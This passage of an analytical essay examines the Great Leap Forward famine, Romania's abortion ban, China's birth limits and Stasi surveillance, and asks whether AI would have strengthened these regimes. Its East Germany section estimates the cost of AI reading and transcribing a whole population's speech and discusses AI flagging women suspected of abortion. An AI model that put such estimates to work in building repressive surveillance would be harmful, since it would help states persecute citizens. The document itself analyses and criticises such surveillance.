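Ambition is one possible reason. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces by the party rank of their leaders. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee could hope to become full members, which brought much more power and privilege. Full members had little prospect of promotion because above them was the Politburo, a group of about 20 people that was very hard to enter without having fought alongside the party's founders before 1949 (Farley 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*).

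Kung and Chen found that provinces run by alternate members had about 3% higher excess grain collection and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They concluded that rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

That precise figure deserves little confidence. The American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had already retested the idea by comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between alternate and full membership. The difference in grain collection was three times as large among these officials as among all members. This supports the original claim, though Kung was testing his own theory.

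Officials also had reason to be afraid. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, was surprised by how much he got, and had nearly half a million people punished as "rightists", including many officials. The researchers He and Wu compared about 1,400 counties and found that where the purge had been more severe, officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died.

Severely purged counties might have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties that, by accident of the civil war, the Communists had captured just before or just after a cutoff date. Those captured just after it had more purge victims and, later, more famine deaths. The research is still a working paper, but it suggests that threatening officials can make them obedient while also making their reports worthless.

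Meng and colleagues give politics a smaller role. They combined the 1957 purge with four other signs of political zeal into one measure, which explained very little of the difference in famine deaths between provinces. But they had all five signs for only 17 provinces, and a provincial average can hide large differences between counties. Fear may still explain why some counties suffered more than others, even if quotas explain the differences between provinces.

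### Hayek and Scott on why plans fail

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a general explanation of such failures in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, who know their own fields, machines and customers. Much of it is out of date before a planner receives it, and some of it can't be put into statistics. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it all. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, even if they don't know why.

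China had banned the grain markets that might have worked this way. Prices couldn't rise in a hungry county to attract food from elsewhere, and the planners were using harvest figures two years old. But markets don't always prevent famine. In Bengal in 1943, many rural labourers starved partly because they couldn't afford the food that was for sale.

James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, gave a different explanation in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the term "high modernism" for excessive confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. Governments simplify what they govern, with standard maps, fixed surnames and uniform fields. These simplifications leave out the practical skill people gain by doing a job. Scott thought the worst disasters happened when a government combined them with high modernism and a willingness to use force, and society was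 too weak to resist. During the Leap, officials made farmers plough very deep and plant seedlings very close together. Farmers who could see that the plants would choke one another were in no position to refuse.

Hayek argued that even an honest and gentle planner will fail, and that the remedy is to let prices coordinate the economy. Scott didn't share this faith in markets, because he thought large companies could impose crude uniformity too. He put more weight on force and on people's inability to say no. Faster and more accurate data would therefore answer part of Hayek's objection but little of Scott's, and it may even make a planner more confident in a bad plan.

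### Whether AI would have helped

Yuval Noah Harari has argued that concentrating information in one place was a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, but that machine learning could make it an advantage. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* makes the related claim that AI helps rulers deal with disloyal agents. On this view, satellites and software could have measured each harvest directly during the Leap. Even if the county in the example had reported 400 tonnes, the government would have known that it had 200 and asked for 60.

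Measuring harvests promptly would also have let the government adjust quotas to the size of the harvest. In Meng and colleagues' model, if every province's harvest had matched the government's expectation, the death rate would have been about 10.3 per thousand, close to the average of 10.7 for the three years before the famine. Accurate figures could have had a similar effect if the government had acted on them.

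The software would have needed to observe the crops, though, and not only predict harvests from past ones. The formula that Meng and colleagues used to estimate production explains 93% of the variation in harvests when they fit it to years outside the Leap. A planner with this formula could have spotted the most exaggerated harvest reports. But it assumes that land and labour are as productive as in normal years, so it would probably have overestimated harvests wherever the Leap had sent farm workers off to make steel. Satellite images would avoid most of this error, but estimates based on them would still include grain that rotted in the fields because nobody was there to gather it.

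Measuring what people think is harder, because they can hide it. The political scientist Eddie Yang describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which the more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say. Many citizens publicly support a regime they privately oppose, which is called preference falsification, and others keep quiet. Their posts therefore contain few examples of real dissent for training the software.

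Yang tested this on censorship by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*). According to Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased. The loss of accuracy was larger in times of crisis, when people say what they really think and a government most wants to stop them.

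Adding more censored posts barely improved the accuracy, but adding uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese-speaking Twitter users improved it significantly. Yang's censors could therefore make up some of their loss by using data from freer countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions that such data are only partly useful, because political discussion on Western platforms often differs from the coded language people use on Chinese ones.

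Yang says in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. But his Twitter result suggests that the source of the data matters a great deal, so today's large language models, which learn from text from all over the world, may suffer less from this problem than the system he tested. His 2024 dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, concludes that authoritarian politics can enhance AI's usefulness for repression as well as limit it.

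Yang's experiment is relevant to evidence that Mao's government needed from its people, such as complaints about empty kitchens and warnings that the new farming methods were failing. It applies less to measuring harvests, since crops can be measured without relying on what people are willing to say. The purge of 1957 had taught people to keep complaints and warnings to themselves, while the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, printed hundreds of articles celebrating record crops. An AI trained on what Chinese people were writing in 1958 would therefore have learned that harvests were at record levels.

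China's leaders did have some accurate information. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the other leaders at a meeting in Lushan that there might be a famine. Many of them didn't believe him, and some argued that if harvests had fallen, the cause was lax enforcement of the collective system. The government ignored his reports when it collected grain that autumn. Mao also used the false figures to help silence colleagues who opposed the Leap. Satellite evidence would have been harder to dismiss as disloyal than Peng's warning, but the people who operated the satellite would have had the same reasons as other officials to keep bad news from Mao.

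The government did eagerly use information about where peasants were hiding grain. Cameras and sensors would have made its searches more thorough. If it had used them to enforce the same quotas, more people would have starved, because some families were living on food that officials had failed to find.

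## Births by decree in Romania and China

The Great Leap Forward went wrong partly because officials could report harvests that did not exist. Births are easier to count than grain, so it is easier to tell how far people obeyed orders about them. Communist Romania tried to make its people have more children, and China tried to make its people have fewer. Both governments used a great deal of force for decades.

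### Romania's ban on abortion

From 1957 abortion was legal and free in Romania, and it became the main form of birth control. By 1965 there were four abortions for every live birth. The total fertility rate, the number of children the average woman would have if current birth rates at each age continued, had fallen to 1.9 by 1966. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself.

In October 1966 Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, issued Decree 770, which banned abortion without warning. He wanted a larger population and workforce. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) lists exceptions for women over 45, women with more than four children, dangerous pregnancies, and pregnancies resulting from rape or incest. *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility* (Pop-Eleches, 2009) gives the original age limit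 as 42. The government also stopped importing contraceptives and cut domestic production to a minimum.

Clinics, workplaces and the police helped to enforce the decree. Women had to undergo gynaecological examinations, and married couples who had no child within two years paid extra income tax unless a doctor certified them infertile. The state security police investigated suspected abortions, and doctors who performed them could go to prison. *Children of the Decree*, a master's thesis (Dóczy, 2010), reports that government agents, whom people called the Menstrual Police, also gave women pregnancy tests at work so that the state could find pregnancies early and monitor them until birth.

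The fertility rate rose from 1.9 in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967. The change was even more abrupt than these yearly figures show. Women usually have abortions in the first three months of pregnancy, so the ban took about six months to affect births. From July to October 1967, about three times as many babies were born each month as in the first half of the year.

Births stayed high for three or four years and then fell back. In the mid-1980s the government monitored pregnant women more strictly and raised the threshold for exemption from four children to five, and fertility rose again somewhat. But Pop-Eleches's figures for 1988 and 1989, weighted by the number of women at each level of education, give an average of only about 2.2 children per woman. That was higher than in neighbouring countries, but much closer to the rate before the decree than to the peak.

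Many women had turned to illegal abortions, often performed by people with no medical training. Dóczy cites an estimate that half of these abortions harmed the woman. Romania's maternal death rate was similar to its neighbours' in 1966, but by 1989 it was the highest recorded in Europe, at 170 deaths per 100,000 live births. *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* attributes 87% of these deaths to complications of abortion, which works out to about one abortion death for every 680 live births.

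Other women gave birth to children they could not support. Unofficial estimates suggest that families abandoned 150,000 to 200,000 children or placed them in institutions while the ban was in force. The orphanages were dirty and badly understaffed, and many of the children developed disabilities or caught infectious diseases.

The ban lasted for 23 years, until a revolution overthrew Ceaușescu in December 1989 and the new government repealed it at once. Births fell by about 30% in July 1990, after the same six-month delay as in 1967. In that year there were a million abortions in a country of 22 million people. Pop-Eleches used a survey of women's pregnancies to compare the last two years of the ban with 1991 and 1992:

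| Education | Children per woman, 1988–89 | Children per woman, 1991–92 | Increase in abortions per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 3.22 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| Secondary | 1.93 | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| University | 1.41 | 1.02 | 1.78 |

The end of communism might have made people want fewer children anyway, since economies were collapsing across the region. Pop-Eleches therefore compared Romania with Moldova, where most people are ethnically Romanian and abortion had been legal throughout. Births fell in Moldova too, but by less. Births declined gradually in other former communist countries, but in Romania they dropped suddenly in the month when the repeal would first have affected them.

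To measure the effect over a lifetime, he compared women born around 1930, who were near the end of their fertile years in 1967, with women born around 1950, who spent nearly all of theirs under the ban. Using Hungary to account for other changes, he estimates that the ban led the younger women to have about half a child more each, an increase of 25%. He regards this as an upper limit on how much restricting birth control can raise fertility. Ceaușescu's decree did enlarge the population, but the lifetime increase in children per woman was much smaller than the initial doubling of the birth rate.

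### The children born after the decree

A ruler who wants a bigger workforce presumably also cares how well the extra workers do. *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) found that children born after the ban took effect got more schooling and better jobs than children born just before it. The study used 1992 census data on about 55,000 people born between January and October 1967, a period that includes the months before and after births suddenly increased in June.

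The surprising result came from a change in who was having children. Urban, educated women had been the most likely to have abortions, so the ban increased their share of births. Suppose that 30% of births are to educated mothers, and that 80% of their children finish high school, compared with 40% of other children. Overall, 52% of children finish. If educated mothers' share of births rises to 50%, the overall rate rises to 56%, even if the rate within each group falls by four percentage points.

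To remove this effect, Pop-Eleches compared people from similar family backgrounds who still lived with both parents at the time of the census. Those born after the ban did worse in education and work. He attributes this to their parents not having wanted a child, or not at that time.

Overcrowding was another possible cause, because school year groups suddenly doubled in size. Most people in the main sample had been in the same school year, so they should have experienced the same crowding. But Dóczy points out that children born after 15 September started school a year later, in a group made up entirely of children born under the decree, so crowding may still explain part of the result.

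Dóczy used household surveys from 1994 to 2004 to follow the same generation further into working life. Among people born within 18 months of June 1967, 10.5% of the later-born were unemployed, compared with 9.4% of the earlier-born. The difference is small, and the later-born were also slightly younger. Hjalmarsson, Mitrut and Pop-Eleches (2021), in *The Impact of Abortion on Crime and Crime-Related Behavior*, found that the larger generation committed more crimes in total but not clearly more per person. The evidence that the ban harmed the average child's prospects is therefore stronger for schooling than for crime, and the evidence of harm is strongest for the children in the orphanages.

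### China's birth limits

China's most successful campaign to reduce births began ten years before the one-child policy. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes this 1970s campaign, whose slogan was "later, longer, fewer". Women had to be at least 25 to marry in the cities and 23 in the countryside. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside.

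Local birth-planning workers kept records of each woman's births, contraception and sometimes menstrual cycle. If a woman became pregnant without permission, they harassed her and her family until she had an abortion. They also threatened to deny the baby household registration, which a family needed for ration coupons and schooling. The fertility rate fell from nearly 6 in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

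China's leaders wanted the birth rate to fall further so that income per person would grow faster. Song Jian, a former rocket scientist, led a group whose projections implied that China should have 700 million people or fewer by about 2080. It already had about a billion. In 1980 the government began to promote a limit of one child for all Han Chinese, the ethnic majority.

The campaign was harshest in 1983, when doctors performed 20.7 million sterilizations and 14.4 million abortions and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. That is about one operation for every 19 people in the country. Rural families resisted so strongly that from 1984 most rural areas allowed a second child if the first was a girl. Wikipedia's *One-child policy* also mentions stiff fines for breaking the limits. A fine is a weaker control than sterilization, because a family with enough money can pay it and have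 the child.

Despite all this, fertility fell only briefly in 1980, rose again, and then fluctuated for most of the decade. The government had partly undermined its own policy with a 1980 marriage law that made it easier for couples to marry younger than the previous campaign had allowed. The average age at first marriage dropped by about two years, and Whyte and colleagues cite an estimate that this caused at least 16% of the rise in fertility in 1981.

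China's fertility began a lasting fall below the replacement rate only at the end of the 1980s. By then the government had made local party secretaries responsible for birth targets. An official who missed his target could lose a promotion or even his job, however well the local economy was doing. This tighter control over officials probably helped lower fertility, although incomes and education were also rising quickly.

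### Did the policy prevent 400 million births?

Chinese officials have claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the claim to a study from the late 1990s for the national birth-planning commission. In simplified form, its method was to calculate

births prevented = sum over all years of (projected birth rate − actual birth rate) × population.

The result depends almost entirely on the projection. The study drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998, which gave 28.4 births per thousand people. Whyte and colleagues compared this with 16 countries that had similar birth rates to China's in 1970 and no compulsory birth control. By 1998 the average in those countries had fallen to 22.0, so the study's projection was 29% higher.

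The study counted 338 million births prevented between 1970 and 1998. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, crediting the one-child policy with the results of the earlier campaign. At least 70% of the fall in fertility since 1970 took place before the policy began. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the rest to economic development, and note that China's East Asian neighbours reached similarly low fertility through growth and voluntary family planning.

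They think coercion played the dominant role in the decline during the 1970s, and that the one-child policy added much less because most of the decline had already happened. They do not estimate how many births the policy prevented, and the comparison with 16 other countries gives only a rough idea of what would have happened in China without it. The official figure is almost certainly far too high, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

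### The reversal

In October 2015 China's Communist Party announced that all couples could have two children, and the new limit took effect in 2016. Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, judged that the reform had come too late. In 2021 the government ended the wider system of birth limits, which had lasted half a century.

Births kept falling, except for a rise in 2024. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives the official numbers as 10.62 million in 2021, 9.56 million in 2022, 9.02 million in 2023, 9.54 million in 2024 and 7.92 million in 2025. The 2025 rate of 5.63 births per thousand people was the lowest since records began in 1949, according to AFP's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026). The population shrank by 3.39 million in 2025.

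China's government now pays people to have children. Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) describes a subsidy, introduced in 2025, of 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three. By August 2026, more than 25 million children had received that year's subsidy. The government has also made the last year of kindergarten free and put a tax on condoms. Births in 2025 are a poor test of the subsidy, since parents conceived many of those children before it existed. But 10,800 yuan over three years is unlikely to persuade a couple worried about the cost of housing and school.

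Part of the decline is a delayed effect of the earlier limits. They reduced the number of girls born in the 1990s, leaving fewer women to become mothers in the 2020s, so births would fall even if each woman had as many children as before. Repealing the limits could not change this. The population is also ageing quickly. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reports in *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026) that 15.9% of people are 65 or over, almost as many as the 16.4% who are 15 or younger. It also reports 111.5 boys born for every 100 girls, when 103 to 107 is normal.

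### Why forbidding is easier than compelling

It is easier to stop people from having children than to make them have more. A forbidden birth is hard to hide, since a pregnancy shows within months and the child would have to be concealed for years. A childless couple may be disobeying, but they may also be infertile, so Romania's tax on childless couples needed a medical exemption.

It is also easier for a state to enforce a limit on births than to force people to have more children. A single operation can prevent a woman from ever having another child, with or without her consent, but no single act by the state can make a couple conceive, carry a pregnancy to term and bring up the child for eighteen years. Ceaușescu banned abortion, the most common way to avoid having a baby, but never ordered anyone to have one, and couples looked for other ways to avoid it. After the repeal, pregnancies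 rose by about 1.5 per woman at every level of education, which suggests that under the ban couples had been avoiding pregnancy as well as having illegal abortions.

The difference between forbidding and compelling is one of degree. Romania did raise lifetime fertility, and China's peasants forced the government to relax its limit within four years. Some bans are also hard to enforce because breaking them leaves no evidence, as with private criticism, and some orders are easy to enforce because compliance is easy to check, as with paying a tax.

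Birth rates after each policy ended are a better guide to whether it had changed how many children people wanted. Romanian women had fewer children as soon as they could, so 23 years of compulsion had not made them want large families. It may even have made the next generation want smaller ones. *The inter-generational fertility effect of an abortion ban* (Gutierrez, 2021) found that people whose mothers had been affected by the ban wanted fewer children themselves. In China, families stayed small after the limits ended, but if Whyte and colleagues are right, most of the fall in family size came from rising incomes, education and city life, and would have happened without the one-child rule.

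### What AI monitoring could have detected

Romania tested women for pregnancy only occasionally, and some had abortions between tests. An AI system with access to medical records, phone locations, messages and purchases could have found many of these women, and perhaps used the pattern of their visits to find the people who performed the abortions. It would have needed less human labour than secret police forces, which relied on informants.

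It would also have flagged many innocent women, because miscarriages are common. Suppose that of 1,000 pregnancies, 150 end in miscarriage and 100 in illegal abortion. A system that detected every pregnancy that ended early would flag 250 women, 150 of them innocent. Better data might have distinguished some of the miscarriages from the abortions, but the police would still have had to investigate the rest.

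Couples who avoided pregnancy by abstaining or by withdrawal would have been much harder to catch. Even with perfect detection, the state would have had to decide what to do with a couple who did not conceive. If it had stopped every illegal abortion, fewer women would have died and more children would have been born. Many of those children would have gone to the same orphanages, because the government was not paying for the families it demanded.

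In China, AI could have done much more of the enforcement. It could have used hospital records, cameras and shopping data to find hidden pregnancies and unregistered babies, and to expose officials who underreported births. The menstrual monitors would have been largely unnecessary, though doctors would still have had to perform the operations. Fertility would probably have fallen further in the 1980s.

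That would have made China's present difficulties worse, because the country would have even fewer young adults today. The target itself was wrong, and better information about it was available early. Whyte and colleagues cite a 1985 study that found a two-child limit with enough time between births could have brought fertility to about the replacement rate. The government kept the one-child policy for another thirty years.

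## East Germany: mass surveillance with human labour

Romania's security police investigated illegal abortions among other duties. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, watched for almost anything that might threaten the ruling Socialist Unity Party. It used informants, paper files and hidden microphones, so its records give a good idea of how much labour mass surveillance took before AI, and how much of that labour AI could save.

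### A workforce of 280,000

East Germany had about 16.4 million people in 1989. Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* gives the Stasi's full-time staff as 91,015 on 31 October 1989. BStU, the agency that took charge of the Stasi's files after German reunification, counts another 189,000 unofficial collaborators, who secretly reported on the people around them. That makes one employee or informant for every 59 people.

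About half of the employees did no secret police work themselves. The table applies Gieseke's percentages for the 1980s to the 1989 total.

| Work | Share of staff | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding and security | 22.0% | 20,000 |
| Supplies, typing and administration | 21.6% | 19,700 |
| Political investigation | 15.0% | 13,700 |
| Passport control, searches and other operations | 11.1% | 10,100 |
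| Radio, communications and technical operations | 11.0% | 10,000 |
| Management | 8.9% | 8,100 |
| Medical care, personnel, training and political education | 5.4% | 4,900 |
| Military operations | 5.0% | 4,600 |

Stasi officers were spread thinly. In the essay collection *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (Spiekermann, 2014), the historian Gary Bruce describes the district of Perleberg, where 18 operational officers and about 600 informants covered some 90,000 people. On average, each officer managed about 33 informants and watched about 5,000 residents.

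The Stasi opened letters, listened in on conversations, secretly broke into flats and kept samples of its opponents' body odour. It left behind about 120 kilometres of files. Much of this effort went into keeping people in the country. From 1961 onwards, 70 to 80% of those it arrested had tried to leave East Germany. It also looked into why factories were missing their targets, and checked whether managers, officials and police officers had contacts in the West.

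Most informants belonged to the ruling party, although only about a fifth of adults did. The Stasi therefore had the most sources among people who were already fairly loyal. In the village of Dabel, someone painted hostile graffiti in the 1960s, once on the local policeman's house. The Stasi searched for years without finding the culprits, even though a historian later identified 46 informants among the villagers. Its officers were convinced that people in the village knew who had done it and would not say.

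Workers in East Germany could usually complain about prices and shortages, or tell a political joke, without consequences. Stasi officers classed such talk as "politically unclear" rather than "hostile". The state was much more afraid of people acting together than of what they thought. It treated strikes and joint petitions as crimes, and by the 1970s both had almost disappeared.

East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, later claimed that he had not known how large the Stasi was, and that its minister, Erich Mielke, had told him it had 35,000 employees. Gieseke finds this implausible, though Mielke certainly guarded the figure. When the head of the state planning commission asked for the Stasi's staffing and wage totals in 1989, Mielke had senior party officials refuse. A ruler who doesn't know how many agents he has would struggle to judge how hard they are working.

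### From arrest to disruption

In the 1950s the Stasi relied heavily on arrests and open intimidation. In the mid-1970s it changed its methods to make repression look less public and less brutal from outside, according to LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024). East Germany wanted international recognition and good relations with West Germany, and political prisoners were an embarrassment.

The new approach was called *Zersetzung*, which means decomposition or corrosion. Under Directive 1/76, the Stasi's internal rulebook for such cases, officers were to provoke and exploit disagreements among the regime's opponents to split them up. A case usually began with a hint that someone had broken the law, according to Stasi-Mediathek. Officers then asked about the suspect's family, friends and colleagues, and planned measures against him. They might damage his reputation, arrange for him to fail at work, or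 spread a rumour that he was an informant.

Stasi officers used the files to damage people's friendships and careers. To break up a friendship, an officer had to know who the friends were and what they already suspected about each other. A victim might never find out why his career had stalled, and because he had not been jailed, he could not become famous as a political prisoner.

Disruption probably took more work than arrest. The Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, during a period of better relations with the West. Gieseke mentions labour-intensive disruption as one possible reason, along with others such as the need to watch the foreign diplomats, journalists and visitors now entering the country. In 1983 Mielke ordered a halt to expansion because the economy was in trouble, but the staff kept growing by up to 2% a year until 1987.

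The gentler methods also gave people more room to resist. Konrad Jarausch writes in Spiekermann's collection that fear of the Stasi faded in the 1980s. Some people it tried to recruit told their friends, which made them useless as secret informants. Others stopped caring about promotions, cars and trips to the West, so the state had less to take away.

### The damage informants left behind

Surveillance can harm a country long after the secret police have gone. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) studied whether places with more informants per resident still differed from other places after reunification. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants in places that were already unusual, such as industrial towns or border areas.

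Lichter and colleagues therefore used the way the Stasi was organized. Its regional administrations oversaw the county offices, and some recruited more informants than others. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a regional border could be much alike and still have different numbers of informants. The researchers compared such neighbours, a method called a border discontinuity design. They combined it with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that here isolates how much of the difference in informant numbers came from the regional administration rather than from local conditions.

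Lichter and colleagues found that people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less after reunification. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. Lower trust may be part of the reason, since starting a business usually means relying on strangers. Comparing counties does not capture any harm that surveillance did equally across the whole country.

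AI surveillance might do less damage of this kind, because learning that software has read your letters is different from learning that your neighbour reported them. But it could reduce trust in institutions just as much, and people who suspect that every phone is recording them may be guarded with their friends too.

### What it would cost to listen to everyone

In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI makes East Germany's "human-centric surveillance network" look archaic, because software can now do analysis that used to need people.

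Suppose a government could record everything that 16.4 million people say. Studies in which volunteers wore small recorders have produced averages of roughly 12,000 to 16,000 spoken words a day. At the higher figure, the total is

16.4 million × 16,000 ≈ 262 billion words a day.

A person reading 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in eight hours. Reading everything East Germans said in one day would take about 2.2 million people, or 24 times the Stasi's full-time staff. The Stasi could never have attempted this, and relied on informants to notice what was worth reporting.

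A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four tokens for every three words, the day's speech comes to about 350 billion tokens. If a model costs P dollars per million tokens, reading it all costs

350,000 × P dollars a day.

At $0.10 per million tokens, reading this much text would cost $35,000 a day, or about $13 million a year. At $5, it would cost $1.75 million a day, or about $640 million a year. These costs would be about a quarter lower if people spoke 12,000 words a day, and higher for a language like German, whose long words often break into more tokens. Employing 91,015 people at $50,000 each would cost nearly $4.6 billion a year, about seven times as much as reading with the more expensive model.

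A government also has to record people before it can read what they said. Most East German homes had no telephone, so listening to a family often meant breaking in to hide a microphone. Today most people carry a phone with a microphone, though a government would still need access to it.

Then software has to turn the recordings into text. It takes almost two hours to say 16,000 words, so the country would produce about 29 million hours of speech a day. At ten cents an hour, transcription would cost $2.9 million a day, more than 80 times as much as reading the text with the cheap model. Transcripts of speech from a noisy pub would also contain mistakes that change its meaning.

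Errors by the AI would create a lot more work. At ten words a sentence, the population speaks about 26 billion sentences a day. If the AI wrongly flagged one sentence in a million, it would produce about 26,000 false alarms a day, or roughly two for each of the Stasi's political investigators. With an error rate of one in 100,000, each investigator would get 19 a day. A second AI system could check the alarms, but jokes, quotations and family quarrels would be hard to judge without knowing the people involved.

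Finally, somebody has to act on the results. AI could have done most of the Stasi's typing and listening and much of its analysis. It could also have written the anonymous letters and rumours used for disruption, which would have removed one limit on how many people the Stasi could harass. But it could not have guarded the buildings or arrested anyone.

### How hidden opinions become protests

Recording every conversation would still miss what people are careful never to say. Hidden opposition is central to the economist Timur Kuran's explanation of revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argues that while the opposition looks weak, people misrepresent their political views, which he calls preference falsification, and this makes the government seem stronger than it is. If the opposition appears to grow even slightly, that can encourage others to join it openly, and support for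 the government that seemed solid may collapse.

A simplified version of the choice explains why crowd size matters. Suppose that n people protest, the state can punish K of them, and each punishment does harm F. A protester then faces an expected harm of F × K/n. If being honest in public is worth v to him, he will join when

v > FK/n, or n > FK/v.

The quantity FK/v is his threshold, the number of protesters he needs to see before he joins them. Angry people have low thresholds because their v is high. The state can raise everyone's threshold by making punishments harsher or by increasing the number of people it can punish.

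Suppose each of ten workers in a workshop has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls these thresholds, listed in ascending order, a threshold sequence.

| Thresholds | What the police do | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 20 | Nothing | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 20 | Nothing | 9 |
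| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 20 | Arrest the worker with threshold 2 beforehand | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 20 | Arrest one worker with threshold 1 beforehand | 8 |

In the top row, one worker protests and nobody joins him, because the next two each want to see two others protesting first. If one of those two becomes slightly braver, perhaps because his brother has just escaped to the West, he joins the first protester. Two protesters are enough for the next worker to join, and so on until nine are protesting. Opinion in the workshop has barely changed, so an observer would have had little warning.

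The other rows show that surveillance would help the police when the protest depends on a chain of individuals, because one well-chosen arrest stops it. The same arrest hardly matters when several people are ready to join at each stage. The example also assumes that arrests frighten people, but in practice they may make the remaining workers angrier and lower their thresholds.

Kuran told Persuasion, an online magazine, that uprisings would not surprise anyone if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. AI that could infer private opinions from years of messages and purchases would make uprisings somewhat easier to predict. But the number of protesters it takes for someone to join them also depends on what he expects others to do, and he may not know that number himself until he sees a crowd go by.

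This makes the model much better at explaining revolutions afterwards than at predicting them, since any sudden uprising fits some list of thresholds. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) argues that commentators lost important points from the original theories when they applied them to the "Twitter revolutions" of the Arab Spring. In East Germany, for instance, the thresholds changed largely because of decisions in Moscow and Budapest.

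### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

Soviet tanks put down an uprising in East Germany in June 1953, but the regime could not count on them in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was pursuing reforms that East Germany's leaders rejected, and he had made clear that the governments of eastern Europe would have to manage without his troops.

In September, Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left that way. For 28 years the Berlin Wall had kept people in a country whose rulers they could not vote out. Now anyone could see how many wanted to leave, including young workers with good jobs. Those who stayed had new reason to think their neighbours shared their opinions.

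In Leipzig, people had been gathering on Mondays after prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. On 9 October about 70,000 of them marched through the centre. Many feared a "Chinese solution", since the Chinese army had killed large numbers of protesters in Beijing that June. Thousands of police, soldiers and members of the party's militia were waiting in the city.

The crowd was much larger than the authorities had expected. Three local party officials had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The officials in charge asked Berlin what to do, but Egon Krenz, the member of the party leadership responsible for security, did not call back in time. The commanders let the marchers pass, and nobody fired.

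By the formula, the size of the crowd had already made each protester's risk of arrest small. If the police could hold 1,000 people, a protester in a crowd of 1,000 would expect to be arrested, while one in a crowd of 70,000 would have a chance of about 1.4%. The remaining danger was being shot, which seemed much less likely the following Monday because the security forces had let 70,000 people go home unharmed, and the crowds grew. Honecker resigned on 18 October and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. On 4 December, according to the BStU, citizens in Erfurt became the first to occupy a Stasi office.

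### Would better surveillance have saved the regime?

There is a reasonable case that AI would have helped the Stasi keep control. The opposition groups of the early 1980s were small, which made them easier to disrupt. AI could have compared letters, church attendance and applications to emigrate in every town, and found likely organizers before they met one another. It might also have identified Dabel's graffiti painters. If the protests depended on a few brave people in each place, the Stasi could have removed them early and perhaps kept the country quiet for longer.

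By the autumn of 1989, though, the state had plenty of information. The Stasi had informants throughout the opposition, and the Leipzig marches started at the same time each week near the same church. Stasi reports also described the growing discontent, but according to Jarausch, party leaders refused to believe that the population was becoming more restive. They might have dismissed a report from an AI system just as easily. Even the complete list of dissenters that Amodei imagines would have been little use if it included most of the country, because the Stasi could not arrest that many people.

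Better surveillance could have made a difference after the march by removing some of the safety of being in a crowd. The Stasi had to catch protesters on the night or rely on informants to name them later. With cameras and phone records, it could have identified most of the 70,000 and then dismissed, fined or imprisoned them a few hundred at a time. In the formula, K would have been much larger. But the threat only works if people expect the regime to last long enough to carry it out, and in October 1989 many had begun to doubt that it would.

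Rule by decree also requires officials who will carry out the decrees. Officials in the local offices that ignored Mielke's order for mass arrests that month knew where to find many of the people he wanted. They also knew that no Soviet tanks were coming, and that they might soon have to answer to a different government for what they had done.

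## El Salvador and the claim that united elites can solve hard problems

Unlike the East German officials of October 1989, El Salvador's police and soldiers obeyed when their government ordered mass arrests. Since March 2022 they have detained about 1.5% of the population. The country had one of the world's highest murder rates in 2015 and now has one of the lowest. Its government relied on human enforcers, so El Salvador is the best recent evidence that a state can solve hard problems without AI if the people at the top agree.

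### Dercon's development bargain

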